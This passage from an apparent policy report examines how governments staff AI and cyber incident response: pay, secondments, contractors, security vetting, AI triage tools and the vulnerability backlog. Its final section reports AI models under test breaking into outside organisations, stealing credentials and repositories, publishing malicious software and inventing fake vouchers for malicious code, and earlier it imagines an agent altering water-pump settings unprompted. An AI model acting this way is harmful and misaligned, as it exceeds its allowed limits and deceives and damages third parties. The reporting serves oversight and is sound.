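At $23,000 each, that money would cover about 1,200 people a year for five years, more than a third of the agency's staff. A payment spread this widely can't do much to retain the few people other employers most want. CISA also didn't know who had received the money, so it couldn't check whether recipients stayed longer than others. The scheme was badly managed, so its failure doesn't show whether a well-aimed bonus would work.

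Some people do join government for its mission. Irving and Leung almost certainly gave up a lot of money to join the British government. Salvador and colleagues argue that many top AI researchers choose employers for their mission and start-up feel, and that government has a poor reputation for both. They cite a federal survey in which only 47% of employees believed that their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. That would bother ambitious people most, and they can leave most easily.

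Job security used to make up for some of the pay gap. Someone who chose a $150,000 agency job over $186,000 at a security firm could expect to keep that job through a recession. Since 2025 that expectation has been much weaker. The federal government lost 377,722 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, according to GAO figures in Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*. Most left voluntarily, but that includes people who took buyouts because they feared layoffs.

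New recruits have particular reason to worry because they begin on probation or a trial period, and probationary employees were among the first that agencies dismissed in 2025. An experienced responder who moved to CISA now would give up the standing they had earned elsewhere and join the least protected employees, at an agency whose budget request would still cut hundreds of posts.

The administration has since changed course on recruiting. By June 2026 OPM was promoting methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job sites for students and hiring notices shared across agencies (Newhouse (2026), *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August it told agencies to put technical recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and to draw at least 33% of outside hires from early-career candidates (Newhouse (2026), *OPM tells agencies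 to put tech recruiting at the center*). The government needs younger staff, since only 7% of its workforce is under 30. But early-career hires won't replace the senior people who left, and an agency responding to an incident needs someone who has handled one before.

Rules on leaving government for industry probably discourage a few candidates. US law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on specific matters they handled personally, but usually lets them take a job with the companies involved. EU staff must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving, and the institution can restrict or forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. An evaluator who expects to move between AI companies and government throughout their career might see these restrictions as a serious drawback.

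Looser rules would also have a drawback, because an AI Office inspector who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Tech Force depends on movement between government and industry. About thirty companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, have agreed to support it, and partners commit to considering its former fellows for jobs. This makes the programme more attractive, but it also makes it a poor source of investigators for incidents at those companies.

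### How much is pay and how much is process

Pay explains very little about why junior posts stay empty. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). A DHS cyber internship scheme received over 1,000 applications in one day. The likely causes are a lack of money or approval to fill the posts, slow clearances, and a shortage of experienced people to train newcomers.

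The role of pay is less clear for experienced forensic analysts and threat hunters. With a pension and a bonus, their government salary roughly matches what a good security firm would pay, so I think the months of waiting and the loss of job security explain most of the vacancies, and pay matters much less. DHS's experience supports this, because it raised pay for these people and then took two and a half years to hire 189. The main evidence against my view is that its recruits were mostly junior, as one would expect if senior people were still turning down the pay.

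Pay matters most when hiring people who can evaluate advanced AI models. A typical engineer at a leading AI company earns at least double the federal pay limit, and faster clearance won't close that gap. Some will come anyway for the work, and AISI shows that a government can build a strong team this way, but an agency that relies on idealism will find it hard to replace anyone who leaves.

Closing that gap would be cheap because governments need so few of these people. Salvador and colleagues suggest letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the ordinary pay and hiring rules, modelled on an existing Pentagon scheme. Paying 20 evaluators an extra $250,000 a year each would cost $5 million. That is half of CAISI's yearly budget, so the centre couldn't pay for it alone, but it is less than a fifth of what CISA was spending each year on retention payments without knowing who received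 them.

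## Secondees, contractors and outside experts

Even the fastest federal hiring takes about two months, and many emergencies are over by then. Governments therefore also borrow technical people from universities, companies and laboratories. Whether they can help in an emergency depends on who pays them, who directs their work and how soon they may start.

Suppose an AI agent that schedules maintenance for several water companies starts changing pump settings without being told to. The operator switches it off but doesn't know what else it changed. The government's response team needs twelve more specialists to start within 48 hours and stay for six weeks: five forensic analysts, four people who can test the AI model, and three engineers who understand a water plant's controls.

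| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long it lasts | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exchange from a university or nonprofit | Home employer; the agency repays all, some or none | The agency | Up to two years, plus two more | Signed agreement, conflict and security checks |
| Guest researcher at CAISSI | Usually the home institution | The centre and the guest, by agreement | Varies | Agreement with NIST |
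| UK secondment | Home employer, which the department usually repays | The department | Several months to two years | Same checks as for a new employee |
| Privately funded fellowship | A company or foundation | The host agency | Often a year or so | Selection, then the usual checks |
| Contracted response firm | The agency | The firm, within its contract | Length of the contract | Signed contract |
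| National laboratory | The agency | The laboratory, within its agreement | Length of the agreement | Approval by two departments |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, for specific tasks | The experts themselves | Two years, renewable | Appointment to the panel |

In all of these arrangements, what people may see depends mostly on their security clearance and on what the victim and the AI company agree to share.

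### Exchanges, secondments and fellowships

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments, federally funded laboratories and some nonprofits, but not from ordinary companies. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined four departments and agencies that looked likely to use the act often. Officials said an exchange was quicker than hiring an employee or a contractor, and agencies mostly chose people they already worked with. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought in a manager for AI research this way, and the Army Corps of Engineers brought in a professor as needed to help with camouflage research.

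Yet exchange staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each of the four agencies, and many managers had never heard of the scheme. Agencies rarely lent out their own staff because they couldn't spare them for years at a time, and a university might be just as reluctant to lend its best forensic researcher. In the water emergency, the exchange could supply analysts within 48 hours if their agreements were already in place, but probably nobody else.

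CAISSI has a looser arrangement. In December 2025 the centre, then called CAISI, invited AI experts to register their interest in federal jobs, guest research or collaborations through nonprofits. None of the projects it described was emergency work, but a former guest researcher who knew the centre's tools would be more useful in the first week of an emergency than someone new to them.

British departments borrow staff on similar terms. According to the Civil Service, secondees stay on their employer's payroll and go through the same checks as any new recruit. The Civil Service's *Digital Secondments Programme* takes people for up to a year, with a possible second year. They can't start until they have the right clearance. AISI, first called the AI Safety Institute, has used secondments since its early days, and a 2024 advertisement offered a post there as a loan or secondment of 12 to 24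 months.

The water emergency most needs people who can investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* invites researchers with that skill, but for work more than a year away. Everyone must pass a criminal record check and get basic clearance before starting a post at AISI. According to the institute's *Careers* page, higher levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest. A researcher hired straight from California would therefore normally wait years to see secret intelligence about an incident.

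The nearest British equivalent to a standing pool is Industry 100, run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has a record 160 secondees, all with security clearance and still paid by their employers. They work between one day a week and one day a month, which together is equivalent to roughly 8 to 32 full-time staff. NCSC teams rated over 80% of them as at least "valuable", though the teams were judging people they had agreed to host.

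In the water emergency, these secondees would have the clearance and know the NCSC's people. But each would have to work about 30 days in six weeks, which would take 30 weeks at one day a week. Employers who agreed to the smaller commitment might refuse to release them for that long.

Private money pays for some placements. In the UK, C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) offered secondments into DSIT, with up to £85,000 a year towards each fellow's salary. Meta, which develops AI models, funded the scheme through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute. Fellowships like this have application deadlines and fixed terms, so they can fill a gap in a team but can't supply a dozen people within days.

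### Contractors and national laboratories

A response firm can be on site within hours if it already has a contract. Some agencies and companies pay a retainer, a regular fee that guarantees help when they call. A firm with a large enough team could probably supply all five forensic analysts for the water emergency. But it might have nobody who could test the AI model, and if the agent had affected many companies at once, the firm's private clients would need help at the same time.

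CISA relied heavily on contractors, and in 2025 it lost many of them. In late February the government ended a contract for one of CISA's red teams, and about a week later it ended another. Christopher Chenoweth, who worked under the first contract, wrote that the cut affected more than 100 people, including support staff, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*. CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team and that the decision affected no employee's job. Both accounts can be true, because the people who lost work were not CISA employees and would not appear in its headcount.

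The cuts reached threat hunting in April. CISA told more than 500 threat hunters by email that it had stopped using one search tool, Censys, and would soon lose another, Google's VirusTotal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA warns threat hunting staff of end to Google, Censys contracts* (2025). Contractors from two firms, Nightwing and Peraton, had to hand in their phones that week. The 500 may have included contractors, so the figure isn't a reliable count of CISA's own hunters. The hunters who stayed had fewer tools until CISA found replacements.

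In July, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which wrote the AI playbook that Raunak and Cihon drew on, went from more than 100 support contractors to 10. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the contract with the firm ICF had expired while an extension waited for approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security's office. The contractors wrote memos, arranged meetings and helped the few federal staff keep in touch with more than 100 agencies. CISA kept the last ten on two-week extensions. The cut happened without anyone having to decide to dismiss the contractors, and an employer would struggle to dismiss 100 permanent staff that quickly.

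National laboratories also rely on agreements to work for other agencies. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory helped analyse data from CyberSentry, a network of sensors that CISA offers to power plants, hospitals and water companies. The agreement covering this work lapsed on 20 July 2025. Two days later the laboratory's Nate Gleason told Congress that "our threat hunters stopped monitoring networks on Sunday", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Renewal needed signatures from the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy, which sponsors the laboratory.

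CISA said the lapse had not affected CyberSentry's daily operations, and other teams were still reading the data. But the lapse matters for the water emergency, because the laboratory's staff study how failures spread between utilities and are an obvious source of the three control engineers. They could come at once under a current agreement, but under a lapsed one they would have to wait for two departments.

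### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The European Union chose its outside experts in advance. On 1 June 2026 it appointed 60 people with experience in fields such as advanced AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed eight and a half months earlier. The experts advise the AI Office and national authorities, and may evaluate models for the AI Office. They must also maintain confidentiality and publish their interests, so some of the checks that delay other outsiders are already done.

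The panel's powers are limited and slow to use. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It can also ask for a developer's documents, but only if a third of its members (20 people) support the request, and the AI Office may refuse.

The experts may not take instructions from anyone. That protects their advice from political pressure, but it also means the AI Office can't order them to a water company on Saturday morning. A few might volunteer to test the model, and the panel is probably the EU's best source for the four evaluators. It is much less likely to supply forensic analysts. At least one expert must come from each member state, which limits how far the Commission could choose by specialism.

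### Reserves and volunteers

A reserve is meant to save time by signing people up before an emergency. Salvador and colleagues proposed a Tech Force Reserve whose members could serve up to 130 days a year, enough for four emergencies like the one at the water companies, at 30 working days each. Their proposal would have Congress authorise $100 million for a Pentagon pilot, to cover pay and security clearances. Paying for clearances in advance would help most within 48 hours. But the pilot would be for a military that is adopting AI, and the proposal doesn't oblige employers to release reservists.

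Several US states have civilian cyber volunteers. Michigan founded its Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013, but at first the volunteers could deploy only if the governor declared a state of emergency. A 2017 law let them help local governments and other organisations without one. Most attacks on a town or a school never lead to a declared emergency, so a reserve with a high threshold for deployment will go unused in incidents it could have handled.

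The National Guard, made up mostly of part-time soldiers, is a reserve that has responded to a real cyberattack. In July 2025 an attack hit the city of St Paul, Minnesota, and the governor called in the Guard's cyber specialists four days after the city detected it. Guard members train together, many already hold clearances, and the law protects their civilian jobs while they serve. Even so, they would have missed the 48-hour deadline, largely because of that delay.

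Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, the EU pays private response firms in advance to help member states with serious incidents. These firms make up the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve. The law allows up to 48 hours just to answer a request. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has €36 million to run the reserve for three years, or €12 million a year. If a specialist cost €2,000 a day, a hypothetical price, twelve people for 30 days would cost €720,000, and the annual budget would cover about sixteen such emergencies across the EU. That seems a reasonable start for ordinary cyberattacks, but these firms are unlikely to have many people who can evaluate an advanced AI model.

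### Who could arrive within 48 hours

No government can clear a new person in two days. In the United States, investigation and adjudication (the decision on whether to grant access) for a Secret clearance take 176 days on average, according to figures reported by ClearanceJobs. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* gives a lower official figure of 44 days for investigating a Secret case, but that excludes adjudication and the slowest tenth of cases.

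Agencies let people start work early, based on a preliminary decision, more than 144,000 times in 2025, saving an estimated 132 days each time, according to the recruiters' article *What DCSA Actually Does*. A 176-day wait shortened by 132 days would still last about six weeks, the same length as the emergency.

Vetting is quicker in Britain. The government's vetting service aims to complete most standard security checks within 25 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, and in November 2025 a minister said it was consistently meeting its targets (Parallel Parliament, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). If vetting took 25 days, a specialist who applied on the first day of the emergency would arrive with 17 days left.

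An outside expert needs clearance, an employer's permission and no stake in the outcome. Suppose half the people on a government's list already have clearance, and a third of employers will release someone within two days. Suppose also that three-quarters of the forensic analysts and engineers have no conflict of interest, but only a quarter of the model evaluators have none, because many evaluators work for AI companies or own shares in them.

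On those assumptions, one in eight analysts and engineers could come, so the government needs a list of 64 to get eight. Only one in 24 evaluators could come, so it needs another 96 names to get four. In total, it needs 160 names to get twelve people.

Clearing everyone in advance cuts the list to 80. If employers have also promised to release their staff, about 27 names are enough, and 16 of them are evaluators. All the rates are invented, but it should be widely true that doing the paperwork early removes most of the problem and leaves mainly a shortage of evaluators who are independent of the companies.

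Some of the work may not need a high clearance. A team could give uncleared analysts copies of the agent's logs with customers' data removed, and restrict secret intelligence to the few who have clearance. Staff would have little time to prepare those copies during an incident, so the agency would have to practise beforehand.

### What borrowed people cost

Britain has the best figures on cost. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), based partly on a survey of 120 public organisations, found that the average contractor in central government cost three times as much a year as the average civil servant. Across the public sector, contractors made up about 18% of digital and data staff and 40% of staff costs. Limits on permanent headcount had made it easier for departments to hire contractors than permanent staff.

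The review compared the average costs of contractors and permanent staff without matching them by job. Departments often use contractors for scarce skills that would also cost more in a permanent post, so part of the threefold gap probably reflects the kind of work. A gap that large is still hard to justify for ordinary year-round jobs.

Contractors can cost less than permanent staff in an emergency because the need is short. At three times the price of employees, twelve contractors working for six weeks cost as much as twelve employees do for 18 weeks, or about 35% of the cost of employing twelve people all year. Contractors would still be cheaper with two such emergencies a year, but slightly more expensive with three. This comparison leaves out retainers and emergency rates, which make contractors more expensive, and the useful work that permanent staff do between emergencies.

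Exchange staff can also be expensive. They made up 12% of the workforce at the National Science Foundation, which funds US research, but 17% of its staff costs, according to EPTA's *National Science Foundation*. They therefore cost about one and a half times as much per person as other staff, probably in part because many were senior scientists. Federal pay caps did not apply to them, so an agency that can't offer an AI evaluator a competitive salary may be able to reimburse a university that does. GAO reported that the foundation later began asking universities to cover 10% of new arrivals' salary and benefits.

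### Conflicts, lost knowledge and dependence

The people who know an AI model best usually work for the company that made it, which may be the company under investigation. The US bars officials from handling matters that affect their own finances, and for exchange staff the ban also covers their home employer's finances. Britain relies more on separate arrangements for each body. UKRI's *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* keeps secondees out of funding decisions in their own field, and the UK government agreed limits with AISI's chair on the investments he could hold.

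Those rules work well for grants, since somebody else can make the decision. In an AI incident, excluding everyone from the relevant field would exclude the people the government wanted to borrow. A better answer is to have the company's engineers explain how the agent worked, much as witnesses would, and have people with no stake test the explanation and write the findings. Engineers from a rival company also have a conflict of interest, because they would see a competitor's secrets and might gain from a harsh verdict.

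Privately funded posts raise a similar worry. In 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to pay for dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, and Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of the exchange scheme. In *Governing by Assignment*, Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue for supervising people according to their duties, since someone who analyses data for one project raises fewer concerns than someone who runs an office. They concede the problem but call the arrangement "vastly superior to not governing at all". That is a good reason to accept a funded data analyst, but a much weaker reason to let an AI company's grant pay the salary of someone who investigates that company.

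Outsiders also take what they learned with them when they leave, a loss that DSIT's review noted. But permanent staff leave too, as CISA's did, and the same reservist may return several times. Good notes from a six-week stint are also easier to hand over than habits built up over six years. Someone still has to be there to receive the notes, however, and a team made up entirely of contractors has no permanent staff to do so.

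Governments can also become dependent on a few suppliers. In early 2025 the US government asked agencies to report all their contracts with any of ten consulting firms. In *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform*, Burton (2025), who had monitored the tax agency's IT modernisation for the Treasury, at first saw the effort to trim such contracts as a hopeful sign. Keeping several firms on retainer reduces the risk from one of them failing or raising its price, but it doesn't help when the government lets its own contract lapse, as happened with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

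The strongest objection to relying on outsiders is that government needs insiders who can direct them. Only 28% of the leaders who answered DSIT's survey thought their organisation could properly monitor its suppliers' performance. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates contracts for the British public sector, had 120 specialists in digital purchasing, while public bodies spent at least £14 billion a year on technology, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025). The National Audit Office's *Public services can benefit from government improving how it works* concluded that government had too few people with these skills. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the same argument about the United States, where it reports that the federal government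 spends twice as much on contractors as on employees.

Cui and colleagues suggest borrowing academics to help supervise contractors. That could work in a long project, but agencies differ on how much authority they give borrowed staff. GAO found that NASA let exchange staff manage federal employees' performance, while the General Services Administration did not let them supervise at all. Borrowed experts need less authority in an emergency, since they can assign technical tasks to employees without managing their performance, but a permanent official still has to answer for the decisions.

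A shortage of permanent specialists can limit how many outsiders an agency uses. If one permanent specialist can direct four outsiders, the twelve outsiders at the water companies need three specialists. An agency with only one can use four of the outsiders, and the other eight will wait for instructions.

### Work to borrow and work to keep

Outsiders are suited to specialised, short-term work that is easy to check. In the water emergency, they could copy and read the logs, rerun the AI model in a test setting, and compare each pump's settings with the plant's records. An engineer from a national laboratory could advise whether a plant was safe to restart. It would not make sense for a government to employ water engineers at a cyber agency all year in case an AI agent went wrong at a pumping station.

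Permanent staff should do the work that starts before anyone knows there is an emergency, such as reading incoming reports, watching networks and knowing whom to call at each utility. The lapse at Lawrence Livermore is a good reason not to make continuous monitoring depend on an agreement that needs renewing. Permanent officials should also demand records, decide which plants get help first and determine whether the agent had followed an attacker's instruction, because these tasks involve using public power or are hard to check afterwards.

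An agency also needs at least a few permanent model evaluators. They are the specialists it is least likely to find outside without a conflict of interest, and without its own, it can't tell whether a borrowed evaluator is right. One of them should also keep the list of outside experts, renew their agreements before they expire, and call them a few times a year to find out who has changed jobs.

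## Whether AI tools reduce the staff needed

An agency that can't hire or borrow enough analysts can try to get more work out of the ones it has. AI agents can already sort incoming reports, read logs and search code for flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that with enough coordination these tools would let defenders detect, evaluate and repair at "machine speed". Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. If so, agencies could do the same work with fewer staff.

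The opposite argument is that better AI tools make a staff shortage worse. Attackers and independent researchers have them too, so agencies have more flaws, attacks and reports to handle, and people still have to check the tools' results and decide what to do.

### What agencies have measured

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes the best-documented test. For a month, nine government organisations used advanced models to scan the government's public code at weekly hackathons. Each team built its own tools. One team ran every repository through six AI stages, each testing the conclusions of the one before, and then a team member checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanning software first and gave the models its results as leads.

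The teams found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model usage fees, or about £32 each. Departments fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

That price excludes staff time. The centre published no staff hours, and no team searched the same code without AI, so the pilot can't show how many specialists the tools replaced. If each organisation had sent two people for one day a week at £400 a day, their time would have cost £28,800, more than double the fees. Departments also already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had contained them.

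Public code is also an easy case, because departments could share it with AI companies after little extra review, whereas the logs from a hospital break-in contain patients' data. Even with public code, the centre found that agents produced possible findings "far faster than humans can validate them".

The AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it used AI to look for errors in the setup of its own cloud systems. It found some, but the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

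In May 2026, CISA officials said that the biggest gains from AI automation had come in security operations, where it helps analysts triage threats quickly, according to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026). They gave no figures for time or staff saved, and said that old systems and workflows were slowing adoption.

By July a CISA team that runs hacking exercises across government was using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code. Sources told Reuters that Mythos had found many vulnerabilities but did not give a number, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). CISA still needs people to choose and supervise such tools, and as of May it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, Axios reported.

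CISA could easily run a better test by assigning incoming reports at random to analysts with and without the tool, then comparing the hours they spend and the mistakes they make.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

At the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, reports have grown faster than the capacity to process them. Researchers and software companies report flaws to a public list. NVD analysts then add details, such as how severe each flaw is and which products it affects, in a step called enrichment. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first, and automated tools use them to find vulnerable machines.

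The analysts are contractors, nearly all from a single firm, and until 2024 they generally kept up. *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the inspector general of NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, traces the backlog to a contract that lapsed in February 2024. A larger company had bought the contractor, making it ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers had known this since July 2022. CISA, which paid nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about half the database's funding, had also stopped contributing.

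NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

NIST had publicly promised to clear the backlog by September 2024. That would have taken about 6,200 enrichments a month, and the analysts had never managed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else would have reached only about 5,300. Staff capacity was therefore a bottleneck, although NIST made it worse by giving the analysts other tasks and duplicating work CISA was already doing.

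NIST's lawyers complained that the evaluation ignored the spread of AI and the accompanying surge in discovered flaws. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. But the backlog began when the contract lapsed, about two years before Mythos appeared, so AI-found flaws probably did not start it, though they may have helped to sustain it.

NIST (2026) reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, but did not say how many came from AI tools. The inspector general projected more than 60,000 submissions for the whole year, an average of more than 5,000 a month. Analysts would have to match their record monthly output every month to keep the backlog from growing.

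NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. Some of that gain probably came from ordinary improvements, such as better internal software and the use of severity scores that others supplied. NIST says it is still developing the automated systems it needs in the long term.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw. It now gives priority to those most likely to cause widespread harm and no longer routinely scores flaws that already have a score. It moved the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, explained that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The change makes sense, but it shortened the queue by removing flaws without analyzing them.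 Security teams that need details on a lower-priority flaw must ask NIST for them or work them out themselves.

CISA made a similar choice in June, when it told federal agencies to prioritize patches by risk instead of patching everything as fast as possible (PYMNTS, *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push*, 2026). So far, both agencies have coped with the volume mainly by dropping less important work.

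It is unclear how much of the enrichment AI could take over. Two specialists in the inspector general's office independently scored the same 69 flaws. Their assessments matched exactly for only eight, or 12%, and an AI model was similarly inconsistent. An exact match is a strict test, and NIST says its own analysts train for months and double-check every score. But when trained people disagree this often, an agency has no agreed answers to check an AI tool's work against.

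### Gold Eagle and the flaws AI finds

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to Ticong's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026). Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic also reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

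Developers have fixed more flaws since June, but the number still unfixed has grown by more. Cable's figures in June implied that developers had fixed about 90 of 1,500 flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share fixed had doubled to 12%, but the number without a known patch had risen from about 1,400 to nearly 4,500. Some of those were probably disclosed too recently for developers to have fixed them.

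Gold Eagle is the US government's attempt to manage this flood. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it began work in mid-July, housed in the Treasury with support from CISA and the Pentagon. It is supposed to use advanced AI to check reports of flaws, merge duplicates and tell defenders which flaws to fix first, and to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice. The White House (2026) called it a "force multiplier" and said it relied on existing government authorities and resources, which suggests it came with few new staff.

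Reports were to arrive through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software companies fix flaws before they become public. Software would rank the reports before the centre's staff took them up with the companies. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the centre lacked the funding for enough analysts. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review.

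In September CISA replaced VINCE with a version that it hosts and manages itself. The new system automates part of the work of publishing advisories (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). This may save some staff time, but running the system also adds work for an agency that is already short of staff.

Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validating reports were "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. If he is right, the shortage moves from people who check reports to people who repair software, most of whom don't work for the government. Moussouris wanted the clearinghouse to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether it had helped.

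### If the time per case halves and the cases triple

The hypothetical office described earlier needed 14 analysts to close 42 cases a week. Suppose each analyst works 36 hours a week and spends 12 hours on each case. Eight of those hours are for sorting the report and reading logs, and four are for deciding what happened, talking to the company and writing up the result.

An AI tool then takes over the eight hours of sorting and reading, but an analyst needs two hours to check its work, so the time per case falls from 12 hours to six. All the numbers in this table are invented.

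| | Cases needing a person each week | Hours per case | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 42 | 12 | 14 |
| Tool, same number of cases | 42 | 6 | 7 |
| Tool, three times as many cases | 126 | 6 | 21 |
| Same, but the tool's work needs no checking | 126 | 4 | 14 |
| Same as the third row, but the tool closes half the cases alone | 63 | 6 | 11 |

If the number of cases stays the same, the tool cuts the number of analysts the office needs from 14 to 7. If the number of cases triples, the office needs 21. Even if the tool never made a mistake, the office would need 14 analysts to handle the tripled caseload, because each case would still take four hours of human work.

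The office can get below fourteen staff only if the tool closes many cases without human review, which risks missing real emergencies. If the tool dismisses 63 cases a week and one in a hundred of those is a real emergency, the office misses about 33 emergencies a year. Even finding out how often this happens would require people to recheck a sample of the dismissed cases.

The tripling is less extreme than it looks, since NVD submissions more than tripled in five years. But a flaw does not always lead to an incident. If developers fix flaws before attackers use them, AI tools could eventually reduce the number of incidents, and therefore the number of responders a government needs. For now, repairs are slower than attacks. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant reported that patches arrived an average of seven days after hackers had a working exploit.

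### Work that stays with people

The four hours in the example are hard to automate, partly because some decisions have to be made before the evidence is complete. If an AI agent has changed settings at a water plant, someone with incomplete logs must decide whether to shut the plant, weighing a day without water against a small chance of poisoning people. A model can estimate the risk, but the public will expect an official to answer for the choice.

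Legal decisions also need an official. When the EU AI Office demands documents from a developer or orders a model off the market, the developer can challenge the decision in court, and someone at the office has to justify it. Calls to companies need a person too, because they depend on trust. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software companies have decades of trust in the CERT Coordination Center, which an automated message can't replace. An engineer is more likely to admit an embarrassing mistake to someone they already know.

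A criminal case needs evidence that a witness can explain. An analyst may have to tell a court how investigators copied the logs, what the logs contain and why they point to the accused. A defence lawyer could easily attack a model's conclusion if it changed from one run to the next. The analyst can still use a model to find the twenty relevant lines among a million, as long as they read those lines and check them against the original copy.

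Experienced staff do much of this work, so AI tools will probably reduce the need for junior analysts first. That would save money immediately, but it could leave an agency with nobody to promote when its senior responders retire.

### Using a model like the one under investigation

Investigators need the model that caused an AI incident to test whether it misbehaves again. But if they also use that model, or a closely related one, to read the logs and judge what happened, the weakness that caused the incident may affect its judgment. An agent that treated a planted instruction as a legitimate order could make the same mistake when it reads that instruction in the logs.

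If investigators use a model that runs on the servers of the company they are investigating, the company may be able to see what they ask. Relying on one supplier is risky even without a conflict of interest, because the supplier may change or withdraw its model. An agency that had built its log analysis around that model would then have to pause the analysis until it could switch to another.

An agency may lose little quality by using another model. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code when teams organised the work properly. An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer can watch or withdraw it. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

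GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, which some governments won't accept. Running it on an isolated machine would stop it from sending data abroad but not from giving skewed answers. A sensible precaution would be to keep two models from different developers ready, give both the same logs, and have an analyst examine any disagreements. This still requires analysts. Both models can also make the same mistake, so someone should check a sample of the cases where they agree.

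## The incidents of July and August 2026: was the limit staff, access or legal power?

Between 21 July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that an AI model under test had got into the systems of organisations unconnected to the test. AISI reported an incident of its own in the same weeks. These cases are the best evidence so far on how governments respond when AI agents go beyond their operators' limits. Many of the dates are public, and in AISI's case a public body was both the operator and the responder.

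### What harm followed

OpenAI's agents did the most damage. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored in OpenAI's own cloud systems. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

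Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of one company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's network.

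Less is known about Meta's incident. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness at an unnamed company, but it has released no full report, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The Information reported that the model also changed things inside that company's systems, but Meta has not confirmed this.

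AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of a test, in 10 of 122 runs. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a volunteer maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

### Who noticed and whom they told

| Case | When the agents acted | Who first noticed the outside activity | Public body told | Who investigated |
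|---|---|---|---|---|
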